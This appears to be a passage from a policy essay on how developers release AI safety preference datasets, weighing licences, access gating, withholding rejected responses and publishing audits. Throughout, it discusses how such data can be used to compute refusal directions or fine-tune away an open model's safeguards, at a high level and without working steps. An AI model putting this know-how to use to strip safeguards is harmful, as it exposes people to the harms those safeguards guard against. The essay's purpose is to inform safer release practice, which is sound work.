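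### How publishers release such data now

Preference datasets are released under terms that range from almost unrestricted use to conditions that users must accept before getting the data. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, lists HH-RLHF under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use as long as the copyright notice stays attached. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) says its data is under CC BY-NC 4.0, which requires attribution and forbids commercial use. That dataset has 166,800 preference entries and safety labels in 19 categories of harm. The paper acknowledges that someone could use the same data to train a harmful assistant, and condemns such use.

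A non-commercial licence is poorly suited to preventing people from using a preference dataset to remove safeguards. Someone who does this maliciously may have no commercial purpose, and is unlikely to care about the licence anyway. Meanwhile, a company that wants to make its product safer may have to find another dataset because it does care about the licence.

WildGuardMix is a collection of prompts and responses, labelled for harm and refusal, made to train moderation tools. *WildGuard* (2024) acknowledges that releasing it could help people create harmful content, and mentions a plan to make users agree to terms before they can access it. The moderation model itself has such terms, in the access form on Ai2's *Model Card for WildGuard*. Applicants give their name, organisation, location, email address and intended use, and tick boxes to confirm that they will use the model for research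 and follow Ai2's *Responsible use guidelines*. The guidelines also allow for giving researchers broader access to some tools than the general public gets.

*Tulu 3* (2024), from Ai2, describes the model's post-training data, training code and recipes as fully open source. Ai2 has released the Dolci dataset just as openly.

These access policies can undercut one another when a publisher includes examples from a restricted dataset in an open mixture, because people can then get those examples from the most permissive release. Tülu 3's public fine-tuning data include examples from WildGuardMix, so requiring a form for the original dataset restricts access to those examples only if every public copy requires one too.

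Anthropic was unusually explicit about why it released its red-team transcripts, in which paid participants tried to get harmful answers from AI assistants. (The transcripts are in the same repository as HH-RLHF but are not preference pairs.) *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) lists arguments for and against publishing them. The arguments in favour include building safety classifiers, setting a norm of sharing red-teaming findings, and the expense of collecting the data. Crowdworkers alone cost at least \$60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. The arguments against are the risks of training harmful agents, spreading offensive content and personal information, attracting bad publicity, and exposing unknown weaknesses in deployed systems.

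Anthropic published the transcripts in August 2022, after filtering out text that looked like personal information. In the datasheet, it told users not to train more harmful models with them, but it set no restrictions that would stop anyone from doing so. Few safety researchers or attackers can afford to collect such data themselves, so publishing it helps both. This help matters less now that language models can write much of this material cheaply.

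### Gating, withholding and publishing audits

An access form like WildGuard's leaves the full dataset available to auditors, so it loses less of the benefit of publishing than the other restrictions do. It discourages casual misuse and creates a record of who asked. But applicants supply their own details, and anyone who gets through can copy the files. The *International AI Safety Report* says similarly that removing a model's weights from a hosting platform is a significant barrier for many casual users, but that motivated users can find copies elsewhere. Gating also disadvantages legitimate users who are anonymous, work alone or want to use the data in a way the terms don't cover.

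Licence terms that list the permitted uses in advance will tend to leave out uses that nobody expected. Ai2 moved Dolma, the text collection used to pretrain its first OLMo model, to a more flexible licence after researchers had used it in unexpected ways, such as predicting which data closed models had trained on.

Another option is to publish the prompts and chosen responses but withhold the rejected ones. This prevents people from reading the rejected responses, which matters if they contain working instructions for something dangerous, but it does little to prevent anyone from computing a direction. In nearly half of Dolci's pairs, a small public model wrote the rejected response, and anyone can run that model on the same prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025) also documents a later filtering step, which limited the difference in length between the two responses to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn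 subsets. Methods that use activations at the end of the prompt don't need the rejected responses at all.

Regenerated pairs seem to be a weaker substitute when used for training. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares a released preference mixture with pairs written by a larger and a smaller model. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 on the released mixture raised its average score on seven benchmarks by 3.18 percentage points. Five sets of generated pairs raised it by 0.55 points on average, and the best set raised it by 1.32. The comparison regenerates both sides of each pair and mostly measures general abilities, so it isn't a direct test of withholding. But it suggests that withholding the data could hinder people who want to retrain a model more than people who only want a direction, which is the opposite of what the policy should do.

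A developer could also keep all the pairs private and publish an audit of them. Readers would learn, for example, that the data reward compliance in fictional settings, which might be enough for a company choosing a model. But readers could not check the finding or look for faults the auditor missed, and they would find it hard to repair the model. Ai2 says Goodfire needed the checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations as well as the pairs, because it had to change parts of the training and measure the effects.

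An audit can also disclose too much. A table of concepts is fairly harmless, but a file with the computed direction for a particular open model would be more convenient for an attacker than the pairs, because the attacker would not have to compute anything. A list of the pairs that most weaken refusals would help someone fix the dataset, but it would also show an attacker which pairs to train on. A developer who publishes an audit for safety reasons should therefore decide separately whether and how to release the directions and the scores for individual pairs.

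Outside verification might one day make private data easier to trust. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could let a developer prove it left certain data out of training without revealing the rest. These methods still require too much computation for large models. They also mostly cover simple properties, such as whether particular data were included, so they would not yet be enough to determine whether 260,000 preference pairs reward too much compliance.

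Most developers publish neither the data nor much of an audit. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models from 2025. The documentation for six families mentioned curating data for safety, in two cases in no more than three sentences. Only gpt-oss came with a report on how the model behaved after deliberate tampering. The other developers may have done such work without describing it.

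### Openness, restraint and official guidance

The case for openness is strongest for models whose weights are already public, because attackers have other ways to remove their safeguards, while outside auditors have no good substitute for the actual training pairs. Ai2 could confirm a flaw in its own data because outsiders had been free to look for it. The weaknesses of *Genesis Steering* are visible partly because Tülu's data are public, so it was possible to compare examples inside and outside the training mixture. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that a science of managing the risks of open-weight models needs openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights.

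Publishers also have good reasons for restraint. They can't recall a dataset once others have copied it, and it can outlast the models it was made for. HH-RLHF dates from 2022, and its prompts still gave one of the best refusal directions for models from 2024. If future open-weight models are more capable, a direction derived from the same dataset could do more harm than it can today. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) raises this problem for models, since a comparison at release doesn't show how much harm can follow later, and proposes repeating the evaluation when defined changes occur.

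Assessing marginal risk one release at a time can also mislead publishers. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable. Every dataset publisher can truthfully say that a new release adds little to what others have published. Substitutes for HH-RLHF exist because many publishers chose to release their data. It is probably too late to reverse this for refusal, but the order of releases still matters for safeguards with little public data.

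Official guidance gives only indirect help with such decisions. The *International AI Safety Report*, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has a section on open-weight models that is mainly about weights. It recommends evaluating a model before release, including versions with the protections removed, and describes *staged release*, in which developers gradually give access to larger groups. It lists shared training data as a benefit because the data helps other people understand and adapt a model. Its account of how attackers remove safeguards covers fine-tuning and changes to code, but not the use of preference pairs to find a direction.

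Its advice could easily extend to data. Before publishing a safety dataset, a developer could have a few auditors test whether it weakens safeguards in existing open models more than the best public dataset does. This comparison is essential, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most current evaluations of open models still lack such a systematic baseline. For refusal in Tülu 3 8B, HH-RLHF already scores 0.977, so a new dataset could hardly do much better. For a safeguard without a public dataset, the auditors might find a large difference, which would give the developer a better reason to restrict access.
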